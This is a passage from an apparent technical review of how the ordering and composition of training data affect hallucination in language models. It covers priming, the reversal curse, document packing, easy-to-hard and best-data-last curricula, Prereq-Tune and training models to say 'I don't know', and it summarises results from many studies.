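A single new text can also produce false answers. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught a model a fanciful passage in which vermilion was the colour most associated with joy. The model then described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and began to use the word to describe sand and human skin. The researchers call this priming, after the psychological effect in which exposure to one thing influences a person's response to the next.

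They wrote 1,320 texts with the help of another language model, ranging from plain facts to randomly shuffled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. In separate runs, the researchers added one text to a model's ordinary training, usually in 20 consecutive batches of eight examples. They then gave the model unrelated openings on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is", and compared the keyword's probability before and after training. The priming score is the average of

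probability after training ÷ probability before training

A high score doesn't always mean a false answer. If the probability of "vermilion" rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the score is 100, but the model will still almost never write the word. In many cases, though, the keyword replaced answers to which the model had previously assigned a high probability. Openings on other themes, such as countries or jobs, showed much less priming.

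Sun and colleagues found that the best predictor of priming was the probability that the model gave to the keyword in the new text before training on it. When this probability was below about one in a thousand, training on the text usually caused priming, and above that it caused very little. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, in both fine-tuning and continued pretraining.

The researchers spaced out the exposures by showing a text once every K batches, with K ranging from 1 to 50. Surprising keywords still caused more priming at every spacing. With one exposure every 20 batches, three exposures were enough for this pattern to appear. Ordinary training data between exposures therefore did not prevent priming over gaps of up to 50 batches. Much longer gaps might give different results, since the gain from a single exposure fades over hundreds of steps in pretraining.

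Two changes did reduce priming while the model still learned the text:

- **Stepping stones:** The researchers rewrote a text so that related words prepared the way for the surprising one. For example, instead of stating that ripe bananas are vermilion, the new version first called them "a bright red-orange color". For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this cut the typical priming score by 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama.
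- **Dropping the largest updates:** After training, the researchers undid the 8% of weight changes that were largest and kept the rest. Priming fell by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. In PaLM 2, this did not make the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

The success of stepping stones is good evidence that surprise causes priming. The formula for interference suggests a reason. If the model already assigns high probability to the answer a, then ū is close to u_a and the update is small, whereas a surprising answer produces a large update that can affect the model's answers to similar questions. This can't be the whole explanation, because in PaLM 2 priming rose along with memorisation of the text in the first few training steps, but in Gemma and Llama the two were not linked in this way. Sun and colleagues say that the mechanism is still unknown, as is the reason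 dropping the largest updates works.

### Attention, memory or habit?

Disturbed attention may be as much a result of the damage as a cause. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the feed-forward layers, the model forgot as much as it did in ordinary fine-tuning, even though the attention weights could not change. Zucchet and colleagues also reproduced the collapse of old knowledge in a toy network without attention. The drop in attention that Dang and colleagues measured is consistent with these findings, because attention layers with unchanged weights will still behave differently if the feed-forward layers pass them different information.

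The results for identifiers are also hard to explain by attention alone. The questions about identifiers had the same wording as those about name-like places, so if the model had tied the new answers mainly to that wording, training on identifiers should have made its answers about real places worse too. The two studies' results could both be explained if a memory's key represents the whole question, both the name and the words around it. Errors would then spread furthest when both are similar, but neither study varied the two together.

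The evidence for interference between memories is stronger, provided that "overwritten" doesn't mean erased. In the experiments with invented places, the researchers changed only the names and predicted which sets would do the most damage. But putting familiar facts last helped, which shows that much of the old knowledge was still in the model. Kaplan and colleagues likewise allow that fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to recall a fact without removing the fact itself. Asking about the lost facts in many paraphrases, as Kim and colleagues do, would help show how much remains.

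The model may learn to guess when a question contains an unfamiliar but plausible name. This could explain why identifiers, which look nothing like plausible names, were almost harmless. A general habit of answering without knowledge doesn't explain that result, because identifiers gave the model just as much practice in answering questions about unfamiliar places. The narrower habit would also fit the benefit of putting familiar facts last, since the model then ends its training by practising recall of facts it has already learned.

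Tests of old facts are also poor at detecting such a habit. They measure whether a model can still recall what it has learned, but a habit of guessing should matter most on questions whose answers it hasn't learned, where it should respond "I don't know". Replacing unfamiliar answers in the training data with "I don't know", as Gekhman and colleagues suggest, addresses that problem directly. Self-distillation and KnownPatch might preserve a model's old knowledge but leave it just as likely to make up a birthday for someone it has no information about.

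## Does the order of statements within a text matter?

The order of words in a text can keep a model from answering a question about a fact, even if the model saw that fact many times and late in training. Most language models predict each token only from the tokens before it, so they get no practice at predicting earlier words from later ones.

### Why "A is B" need not teach "B is A"

The sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", about an invented person, trains a model to predict the title from the name. It doesn't train the model to predict the name from the title, because the loss on the name depends only on the text before it, which may be nothing. The sentence "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington" states the same fact and does train the model to predict the name from the title.

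For a name a and a description b, the rules of probability require that

p(a) × p(b | a) = p(b) × p(a | b)

Training on the name-first sentence raises the two terms on the left. If the model's predictions followed the rule exactly, it could calculate p(a | b), the probability of the name given the description. But a network computes each prediction directly from the input text, and its predictions need not be consistent with each other. To apply the rule, it would have to compare how strongly each name it has learned predicts the description.

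### The 2023 experiments

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave this failure its name. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented celebrities. Thirty facts always had the name first, 30 always had the description first, and another 30 appeared both ways round in separate documents, to show the models that facts can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases per order. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results on new questions:

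| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly an artefact, because a description is harder to match word for word than a name, but the zeros reflect a real failure. After training on name-first sentences, the models given a description assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, nor did a model trained on more than ten times as many documents. Nearly all the models could reverse a statement perfectly when it was in the prompt, so they could do the reasoning but couldn't apply it to facts stored in their weights.

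Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for the child in each pair, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. The gap on those pairs is wider than the two figures suggest, since the reverse test included only parents GPT-4 had named. The cause is less certain than in the experiment with invented people, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Privacy training might also have made it withhold answers, though Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

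### A wrong name or no name?

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) lists the reversal curse among the causes of hallucination, on the grounds that models learn associations in only one direction. But a missing association doesn't by itself produce a false answer. Berglund and colleagues told GPT-4 to reply "I don't know" if it had no answer, and they did not count such replies separately from wrong names. Their best-known example is the question of who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is (Tom Cruise). According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), GPT-4 apologised that it didn't have the information, so in this case it failed to recall the name but did not hallucinate.

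Newer models do give wrong answers when the prompt leaves them little room to express doubt. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question was the item that came later in the source text, and the answer to a reverse question was the item that came earlier. Reverse questions were harder for the models. Fewer than 5% of all responses were partly right, unattempted or impossible to check, so most failures must have been wrong answers. However, the prompts asked for only the answer, and the study did not measure how confident the models were.

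Two other studies found wrong names. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) put a statement about a father and son in the prompt, and GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. *DiffER* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order instead of writing from left to right. These models also showed the reversal curse, and their reverse answers were often partly made up, apparently because they handled "Harry" and "Potter" as separate pieces.

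Whether a model invents a name may depend on how familiar the question looks. Ferrando and colleagues found features for known and unknown subjects, which would suggest that a model is more likely to refuse when asked about an obscure name such as Pfeiffer's, and more likely to guess when given a description full of familiar words. None of these reversal experiments tested this.

Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when both were multiple choice. Calderon and colleagues conclude from this that the models had stored the facts but couldn't recall them, though I would draw a weaker conclusion.

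A list of options puts the right name in the prompt, so the model can go from the name to the description, which is the direction it learned. Letting a model write out intermediate steps before it answers ("thinking") helped most with reverse questions and obscure facts, possibly because the model can list candidates and check each one in the learned direction.

### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. The tokens of a text can be predicted in any order, which gives six possible orders for three tokens and D! for D tokens. In a consistent model, the token probabilities multiply to the same probability for the whole text in every order. A model without this consistency has the factorization curse, and it can predict text very well in the order it was trained on but very poorly in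 another.

They link this to hallucination with the example of a database of footballers in which each name comes before the player's position and nationality. A model might memorise every entry and still make up an answer when asked for a player who fits certain criteria. The argument is plausible, but their experiments measured only whether answers exactly matched the correct ones.

The experiments compared left-to-right training with three alternatives. One added a copy of each text with its tokens reversed. The other two hid some of the tokens and trained the model to predict them from the text on both sides, hiding either a fixed share or a share that varied randomly from almost none to almost all. The tests used artificial key–value pairs, synthetic biographies and Wikipedia passages.

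| Training method | Value to key | Birth date to name | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0% | 0% | 14% | 4.3% |
| With reversed copies | 0% | 0% | not reported | not reported |
| Hiding a fixed share | 22% | not reported | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Hiding a varying share | 100% | 68% | 11% | 7.9% |

Varying the share solved the artificial task, but on real text, models trained this way were still wrong more than 90% of the time in the backward direction and did slightly worse than ordinarily trained models in the forward direction. The models in the Wikipedia columns had only 100 million weights. A fine-tuned model with seven billion weights scored 21% forward and 5.2% backward, and its backward score barely changed during fine-tuning.

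Reversed copies failed because they also reversed the words within names. A model that has learned to write "Barrington Daphne" can't necessarily produce "Daphne Barrington". In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reversed the text but kept names whole, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

This remedy can create false statements, because "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply that Bob likes Alice. When Kitouni and colleagues tested relations that don't work both ways, a model trained on whole-name reversals drew the wrong inference 44% of the time. Putting markers around the reversed text reduced this to zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that swapping A and B is valid only if the relation has a proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of".

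### Do newer remedies teach the fact or a second fact?

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internal workings of two models that had overcome the reversal curse. BERT is an older model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Gemma is a left-to-right model, which they trained on texts that were each preceded by a copy with some words hidden. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, BERT got 86.4% right and Gemma 45.0%. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name during training, so that neither model had to work it out from the description.

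The models' internal activations for a fact and its reverse were also far apart. A simple classifier couldn't reliably tell the difference in activations between a fact and its reverse from the difference between a fact and some other fact. The models seem to have stored each direction separately, which suggests that hiding words works for much the same reason as writing the fact both ways.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, trained models without reversed facts. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information about who is married to whom. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before. Their proof that this can work covers a one-layer model and makes the strong assumption that "husband"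 and "wife" have exactly opposite representations. The experiment is still good evidence that a left-to-right model doesn't always need to see the reversed fact to answer a question about it.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) attributes the reversal curse to models representing the same person differently as the subject of a statement and as the answer to a question. Its redesigned models could reverse facts, but only if the designers specified in advance where the names were.

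### Reordering the sentences of a biography

Order within a text can also matter when the question runs in the usual direction, from a name to a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a small model on biographies of all 100,000 of their invented people, fine-tuned it on questions about half of them, and tested it on questions about the other half. They varied the number of biographies per person and the order of the sentences.

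| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five with different wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

The rise from 4.4% to 70% comes from training on the same sentences in several orders, with their wording unchanged. The model did poorly with one biography even though it had memorised the text. When given the biographies in the fixed order, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time.

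The researchers used probes to find where in a biography the model's activations revealed each fact. With one biography in a fixed order, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared, when accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". A question that gives only the name lacks those cues. With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the name was the only cue that always came first, and the probes could identify all six attributes almost perfectly right after it.

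This also explains why the model got 33% of birth dates right, far more than most other attributes and above the 9.7% average. The birth date always came straight after the name.

Mixing questions into pretraining helped even without varied biographies. With one fixed-order biography per person, and questions about half of the people mixed in from the start, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. With more natural biographies written by a language model, the figure was 77.7%. However, questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining, and accuracy fell when that share was smaller. When only some people had varied biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about the rest.

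Allen-Zhu and Li reported the model's accuracy but not its confidence. However, every question in fine-tuning had a definite answer, so the model was not trained to say "I don't know". At 9.7% accuracy, it was presumably giving false answers about people whose biographies it could reproduce.

### When the claim comes before the evidence

Many texts state a conclusion before the grounds for it. A news report opens with the verdict and then describes the trial, and a mathematics book states a theorem before its proof. A left-to-right model has to predict the conclusion without the evidence, which might mean that training rewards guessing. This argument has no clear source, and no one seems to have tested it directly. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published version, but it discusses evidence that is missing from a training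 sequence, not evidence that comes later in it.

The argument is only partly right, because pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If 60% of court reports beginning "The jury found the defendant" continue with "guilty" and the rest with "not guilty", training rewards a model for giving "guilty" a probability of 60%, not 99%.

When the model writes a report, it has to choose one of the two verdicts, and it has learned to state verdicts as flatly as a reporter who was in court. Its wording then expresses more certainty than its probabilities do. If it chooses the wrong verdict, the rest of the report may follow from that error, an effect that *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* calls snowballing.

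Putting the evidence first could help only with claims that a reader could infer from the rest of the text. A text that states someone's birthday usually gives no evidence for it, so moving that sentence would make no difference. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall more when they think before answering. This fits the argument, but it concerns the order in which a model writes its answer, not the order of statements in its training texts.

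### How cutting documents can remove the evidence

Developers usually join documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. The model can't see the previous sequence when it processes the next one. If an article about an earthquake is in one sequence and its summary is in the next, the model has to predict "Monday morning" in the summary without the sentence that gives the time. Ding and colleagues argue that this teaches models to ignore the text they should rely on. A cut can also stop the model from learning a fact, for example by separating a conference's name from its location.

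They illustrate the harm with a sequence in which the first token is a coin flip and each later token matches it with a fixed probability above one half. A model trained on sequences missing the first token predicts complete sequences worse than a model trained on complete ones, even with unlimited data, because it never learns that the first token sets the probabilities for all the later ones.

Their remedy, best-fit packing, cuts only documents longer than a whole sequence. Suppose a sequence holds eight tokens and five documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3 tokens. Joining them in that order and cutting every eight tokens breaks the first three documents. Best-fit packing splits only the 14-token document, into pieces of eight and six tokens. It then puts the six-token piece with the two-token document, and the five-token document with the three-token one, leaving the seven-token document in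 its own sequence. Both methods use four sequences. On real data, best-fit packing needed at most 0.003% more sequences than ordinary cutting.

Ding and colleagues trained models with 13 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of text, and models with 7 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of code. They counted how many of the programs written by the code models used a name without defining it. Best-fit packing cut the share of such programs from 5.1% to 2.4% on one test and from 9.5% to 4.0% on another. Software can reliably detect undefined names, but they are a different kind of error from false claims about the world.

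The results for summaries were mixed. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, a score for how well summaries of news articles matched their sources rose from 32.8% to 39.6%. With sequences four times as long, which need fewer cuts, the score rose by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. A second set of summaries showed no significant change at either length.

### Placing related documents together

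Even when documents aren't badly cut, a training sequence usually contains several unrelated ones. In *In-context Pretraining*, Shi, Min and colleagues (2023) ordered documents so that neighbours covered similar topics. They linked each document to its ten most similar ones and followed these links to build a path that visited every document once. They trained models of 0.3 to 7 billion weights on the same 306 billion tokens in this order and in random order, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of order.

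The table compares the two methods with ordinary training. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a passage with a different name and tests whether the model answers from the passage. MemoTrap gives instructions that conflict with text the model has memorised. The last row shows results from a test of general knowledge without a passage. The two studies used different models, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

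| Test | Ordinary cutting | Best-fit packing | Random neighbours | Related neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 45.6% | 51.0% | 39.6% | 45.8% |
| MemoTrap | 35.6% | 41.6% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 57.0% | 57.2% | 49.3% | 48.0% |

Both methods made models follow the text in their context more closely, but neither clearly improved recall from memory. Shi and colleagues suggest that their model memorised less, presumably because the preceding document often contained the information it needed. Given relevant Wikipedia passages, it scored 51.6% on TriviaQA, compared with 48.1% for the ordinary model.

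These methods should therefore help most when a user supplies a reliable document, and do little for a question about a stranger's birthday. They could do harm if the document is wrong. On NQ-Swap, an answer counts as correct if it matches the one planted in the passage, so a model that scores well is also more likely to repeat a false statement from its prompt.

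## Can a different curriculum reduce hallucination?

Researchers have tried many curricula on language models but have mostly measured loss or accuracy rather than hallucination. Some curricula order the pretraining texts from easy to hard or from low to high quality. Others reorder whole training stages, so that a model learns facts before a skill, or practises answering questions before it reads the documents. Developers can also choose when to teach a model to say "I don't know".

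### From easy to hard

In an easy-to-hard curriculum, developers score every text for difficulty, sort the texts by score and train the model on them in that order. They hope that learning simple patterns first will make rarer ones easier to learn.

Elgaar and Amiri tried three curricula on Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, training each on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the samples by the age at which people usually learn the words, by word frequency or by the variety of verbs. For a model with a billion weights, they had the resources to test only the verb order and a random one. Samples with low scores tended to have a low loss, so the sorting put easier text first, even though much of it was computer code.

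To compare training across the orders, the researchers took 14 measurements of the weights at regular points. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a series of measurements into a few recurring states, or phases. The 14-million-weight models went through the same phases in all four orders, but sorting changed how long each phase lasted and what the model read during it.

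With random order, gradients were noisier in models of up to 70 million weights. In models of up to 160 million, the output layer deteriorated late in training and the loss began to rise again. The sorted orders largely avoided this. The differences between orders had almost disappeared at 410 million weights and stayed small at a billion.

The effects on accuracy were mixed. In a grammar test, the verb order raised accuracy on one kind of question by about nine percentage points on average, but it didn't help the model with 410 million weights. The frequency order lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Reversing the verb order removed much of its advantage, so the benefit depended partly on the direction of sorting.

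Some of the benefit of a curriculum can come from leaving out bad text. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues picked three sorted runs in which accuracy had peaked early and then fallen. They took the data from before each peak, shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models did better than models trained on all the data in random order, which shows that selecting data helps. The sorted runs did better still, which suggests that order also matters. However, the researchers had chosen the point at which each sorted run performed best, which biases the comparison in favour of sorting.

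### Do current models respond to such an order?

Most current language models are left-to-right decoders, whereas BERT is an encoder. In *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026) compared the two types by training models with about 65 million weights for three epochs on ten million sentences from Italian Wikipedia. They sorted the sentences by length, by a readability index that combines sentence and word length, and by a program's score that is also based on vocabulary and grammar. They also tried each order in reverse.

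Each curriculum had three runs, and the baseline consisted of 30 models trained in random orders, which is an unusually good measure of ordinary variation. The data was not quite identical because the two readability scores failed for about 4% of sentences.

The researchers ranked 1,000 test sentences by how well each model predicted them. Decoders trained from easy to hard produced almost the same ranking as those trained in random order, with correlations above 0.93. Only the reversed orders clearly changed the ranking. Encoders were more sensitive to order, especially to sorting by length. Training from easy to hard may therefore do little to change which sentences a decoder assigns higher probabilities, at least for models of this size. But the ranking would stay the same if all the probabilities rose together, so this test could not detect overconfidence.

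Sorting also did not reliably improve what the models learned about language. Probes for 60 linguistic features showed gains mainly in features close to the one used for sorting, such as word length after sorting by the readability index. The encoder that saw the longest sentences first had an early lead on some features because it had processed more tokens. By the tenth checkpoint, it had processed 60 million, compared with 8.7 million for the encoder that saw the shortest sentences first. The lead vanished when the researchers compared models after equal numbers of tokens.

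The score used to order training examples may matter more than sorting itself. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders examples by their estimated influence on the model instead of by features of the language. Its best results beat random order by 12.42 percentage points for an encoder and 4.62 for a decoder. These were the largest gains among several curricula, but the training sets were small.

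### Returning to the easy text

If developers sort training text strictly from easy to hard, the easy text does not reappear later in training. In *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how this affected a model with 160 million weights. They sorted a billion tokens of educational web pages by existing data-selection scores. The model's ability to predict the lowest-scoring tenth improved quickly in the first 30% of training, then got worse in the second half.

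Their remedy is to go through the range of scores several times without repeating any text. With nine texts, numbered from the lowest score to the highest, the orders would be:

| Method | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Sorting | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 |
| Folding | 1 4 7, 2 5 8, 3 6 9 |
| Zig-zag | 1 4 7, 8 5 2, 3 6 9 |

With folding, the model no longer lost its ability to predict the low-scoring pages. The jump from 7 back to 2 caused a spike in the gradients, which the zig-zag order avoided. Too many folds made the order effectively random and removed the benefit. Dai and colleagues also found that ending with the highest-scoring pages helped, as did shuffling texts within short stretches so that neighbours were less alike.

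They combined these ideas in two methods, STR and SAW. Both sort the texts but rearrange them around a few chosen points, using folding in STR and zig-zags in SAW. They picked the best settings with the small model, then used them for larger models and 50 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of science, common sense and language.

| Weights | Random | STR | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
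| 160 million | 40.5% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| 470 million | 44.2% | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| 1 billion | 46.8% | 48.5% | 48.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 47.7% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

Unlike the effects that Elgaar and Amiri found, these gains don't fade steadily as models grow. On a second collection of text, the gains at 1.7 billion weights were smaller, at 1.5 points for STR and 1.1 for SAW. The result is more convincing because the researchers carried the settings over from the small model instead of searching for the best order again at each size.

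Forgetting low-scoring pages could make a model hallucinate more. If obscure people appear mainly on those pages, strict sorting means the model reads about them mostly near the start of training, with little later to refresh what it learned. Dai and colleagues measured how well the model predicted whole pages, so their results don't show whether it forgot facts or only became less used to the pages' style.

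### Why the best data can be wasted at the end

Many developers train on their best data last. They score texts for quality instead of difficulty, then either sort them from worst to best or hold back the best for a final stage. This leaves the model little time to forget the best material. But the learning rate usually falls during training, so the model trains on this material when the updates are smallest.

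*How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the conflict by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the same gradient moved the weights only 1/300 as far at the end as at the peak.

With a constant learning rate, training on the best pages last gave a clearly lower loss than random order. The advantage shrank to almost nothing as the researchers made the decay in learning rate longer or steeper. They measured loss on high-quality text, which favours a model recently trained on such text, but that bias was present under every learning-rate schedule and can't explain why the advantage shrank.

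Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to update the weights, and keeping the learning rate high preserves that noise. The researchers therefore tried averaging the weights of the last six saved copies of the model, which removes some of the noise without shrinking the updates.

| Order | Learning rate | Final model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Falls near the end | Last copy | 50.56% |
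| Best last | Falls near the end | Last copy | 50.34% |
| Random | Constant | Average of six copies | 49.94% |
| Best last | Constant | Average of six copies | 50.95% |

Neither change helped without the other. The curriculum also helped when the learning rate decayed less, to about a third of its peak. Combining a milder decay with averaging raised accuracy by up to 1.64 points over ordinary training.

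Luo and colleagues also tried folding. It did better than strict sorting but worse than random order when the learning rate fell throughout training. This conflicts with the results of Dai and colleagues, who used different data and quality scores, so folding may not be a reliable improvement.

### When the good data should arrive

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examines whether developers should save all the special data for the end or mix it in earlier. The researchers combined general web text with a fixed amount of mathematical text in more than 250 runs. They used two models, one with 630 million weights and a larger one with 2.99 billion, only part of which were active for any one token.

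Suppose that a tenth of the data is mathematical and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. If all the mathematics comes in the last tenth of training, the average learning rate for it is 5% of the peak. If it instead makes up half of the text in the last fifth, the average is 10%. Each mathematical text then has, on average, twice the effect on the weights, but more training follows it, which can weaken that effect.

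The experiments showed the same trade-off. Mixing the mathematics in earlier gave a lower loss on mathematical text when the learning rate fell throughout this final period of training, but saving it all for the end was better when the rate was constant. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end. In all 19 comparisons, the best decay lasted for 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics.

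The best position for good data can also come before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to find it, which is to measure a finished model's loss on each batch it trained on and look for the point in training where that loss is lowest. When the researchers placed the same good data in a different tenth of training in each test, it helped most at that point. If the learning rate drops sharply partway through, the best position can be well before the end. *Straight to Zero* (2025) likewise found that models whose learning rate fell steadily to zero had their lowest loss on batches from slightly before the final phase.

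This qualifies the advantage that later data showed in chronological pretraining. It also fits Zucchet and colleagues' finding that a model can recall facts about the second-to-last group of people it was trained on better than facts about the last group.

### Best-data-last in larger training runs

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports the same interaction. Adding more curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling throughout. The developers changed the data mixture as well as its timing, so the first result can't be attributed to order alone.

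In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a larger and cleaner test, using a two-billion-weight model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For the last 960 billion tokens, they sorted the texts within each source by quality and divided them into 376 blocks, each with nearly the same mix of sources. This kept the subject matter stable, which the orders that Elgaar and Amiri tested did not do.

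On 15 tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, the model averaged 55.99 points when the training data came in random order and 57.17 when the best data came last. It reached 57.81 when the researchers also held the learning rate constant near the end and averaged six copies of the model. The curriculum helped here even under a falling learning rate, unlike in the 2025 experiments.

The researchers warn that some of the high-scoring data used late in training may contain test questions, which could explain part of the gain. An advantage remained after fine-tuning, and they think contamination is unlikely to explain all of it. Contamination is a particular risk for curricula that put the best data last, because text that resembles a test may get a higher quality score.

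Commercial recipes are harder to interpret. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and then again on the best trillion of them. Average scores had stalled but rose again when the second stage began. That stage also repeated the best texts, so the improvement could have come from repetition, selection or order.

### Questions before documents

To update a finished model, developers usually train it on new documents and then on questions about some of them. Pre-instruction-tuning, a method from 2024, puts the questions first:

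1. Train the model on questions and answers.
2. Train it on the documents that contain the new facts.

A model may store facts in a more useful form if it has already practised answering the kind of question that requires them. In the original tests, models trained this way answered more questions about the new documents correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li had seen a similar improvement in recall when they mixed questions into the pretraining of their small model, but neither result concerns confidence.

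### Facts before skills

The following year, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, put the facts first in order to prevent false answers. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts may teach a model to guess. Their method, Prereq-Tune, tries to remove the need to guess:

1. **Teach the facts.** Add a small set of new weights to the model and train only those on statements such as "John Estes was born in 1987", each in several paraphrases.
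2. **Teach the skill.** Freeze the first set, add a second and train it on the task, such as answering questions or writing biographies.
3. **Remove the facts.** Discard the first set and keep the original model with the second.

In a stronger version, the researchers invent people and create several sets of facts about each. The second set of weights has to produce a different answer depending on which facts are in place, so it learns to rely on what the model has stored.

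They tested the method on Llama-3-8B. A program split each long answer into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

| Training | True claims in biographies | Claims per biography | True claims in medical texts | Short questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| Only subjects the model already knows | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
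| Invented data without the facts stage | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The biographies improved mainly because the model made fewer false claims. Multiplying the averages gives about seven true claims per biography for both methods, but 14 false claims with ordinary fine-tuning and about nine with Prereq-Tune. Shorter answers do not explain the whole gain. Among models trained to write biographies of various lengths, Prereq-Tune was the most accurate at each length. The medical texts also improved, with almost no change in the number of claims. On short questions, the gain was only 1.5 points.

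Another test supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers taught the model two conflicting sets of facts about new invented people, such as a woman who is an astrophysicist in one set and an architect in the other. The model gave the answer that matched whichever set was in place about 95% of the time. After the skill training, it also retained almost none of the invented facts from its training once the first set of weights was removed, answering 4% of questions about them correctly, compared with 58% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

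Prereq-Tune is among the best evidence that rearranging training can reduce false statements, but it does not isolate the effect of order. Its facts stage adds data that the other models were not trained on, and it keeps facts and skills in separate weights. A test of order alone would train every model on the same statements and tasks, update the same weights, and change only which came first. KnownPatch, which puts familiar facts last in fine-tuning, comes closer to that design.

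### When to teach "I don't know"

Before developers can label unfamiliar questions "I don't know" for fine-tuning, they usually have to test what the model knows. These labels describe the model only at the time of the test. If it later learns more facts, some labels become wrong, and the new training may make it start guessing again. It therefore makes sense to teach the facts first. Waiting also has a drawback, since Zucchet and colleagues' small model became overconfident about unfamiliar people as soon as it began to learn facts.

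Liu and colleagues control what the model knows, so they do not need to test it first. They leave some invented facts out of the first stage of Prereq-Tune, then train the model in the second stage to answer "I don't know" to questions about those facts. They compare this with the usual method, which uses real questions that the model has failed to answer correctly.

| Response | Usual method | Prereq-Tune |
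|---|---|---|
| Known questions: right answer | 53.20% | 54.94% |
| Known questions: "I don't know" | 35.51% | 33.64% |
| Unknown questions: "I don't know" | 85.32% | 85.63% |

With the new method, the model gave a few more right answers and declined fewer questions that it could have answered. But wrong answers to known questions stayed at about 11%, and the model still attempted about 14% of unknown ones.

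The researchers also taught a middle response, "I think it might be ...", by giving the model fewer paraphrases of some invented facts. When asked about real subjects, the model used the confident form more often for popular ones and the hesitant forms more often for obscure ones. So a model can learn when to hedge by training on invented people, and then apply that skill to facts it learned in pretraining.

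### What the main studies changed and measured

| Study | Model size (weights) | What the researchers reordered | Did frequencies also change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgaar and Amiri | 14 million to 1 billion | Text samples, by vocabulary | No | Loss, accuracy |
| Dini and colleagues | 65 million | Sentences, by readability | Almost none | Loss, linguistic probes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.5 and 1 billion | Texts, by difficulty | In some experiments | Accuracy |
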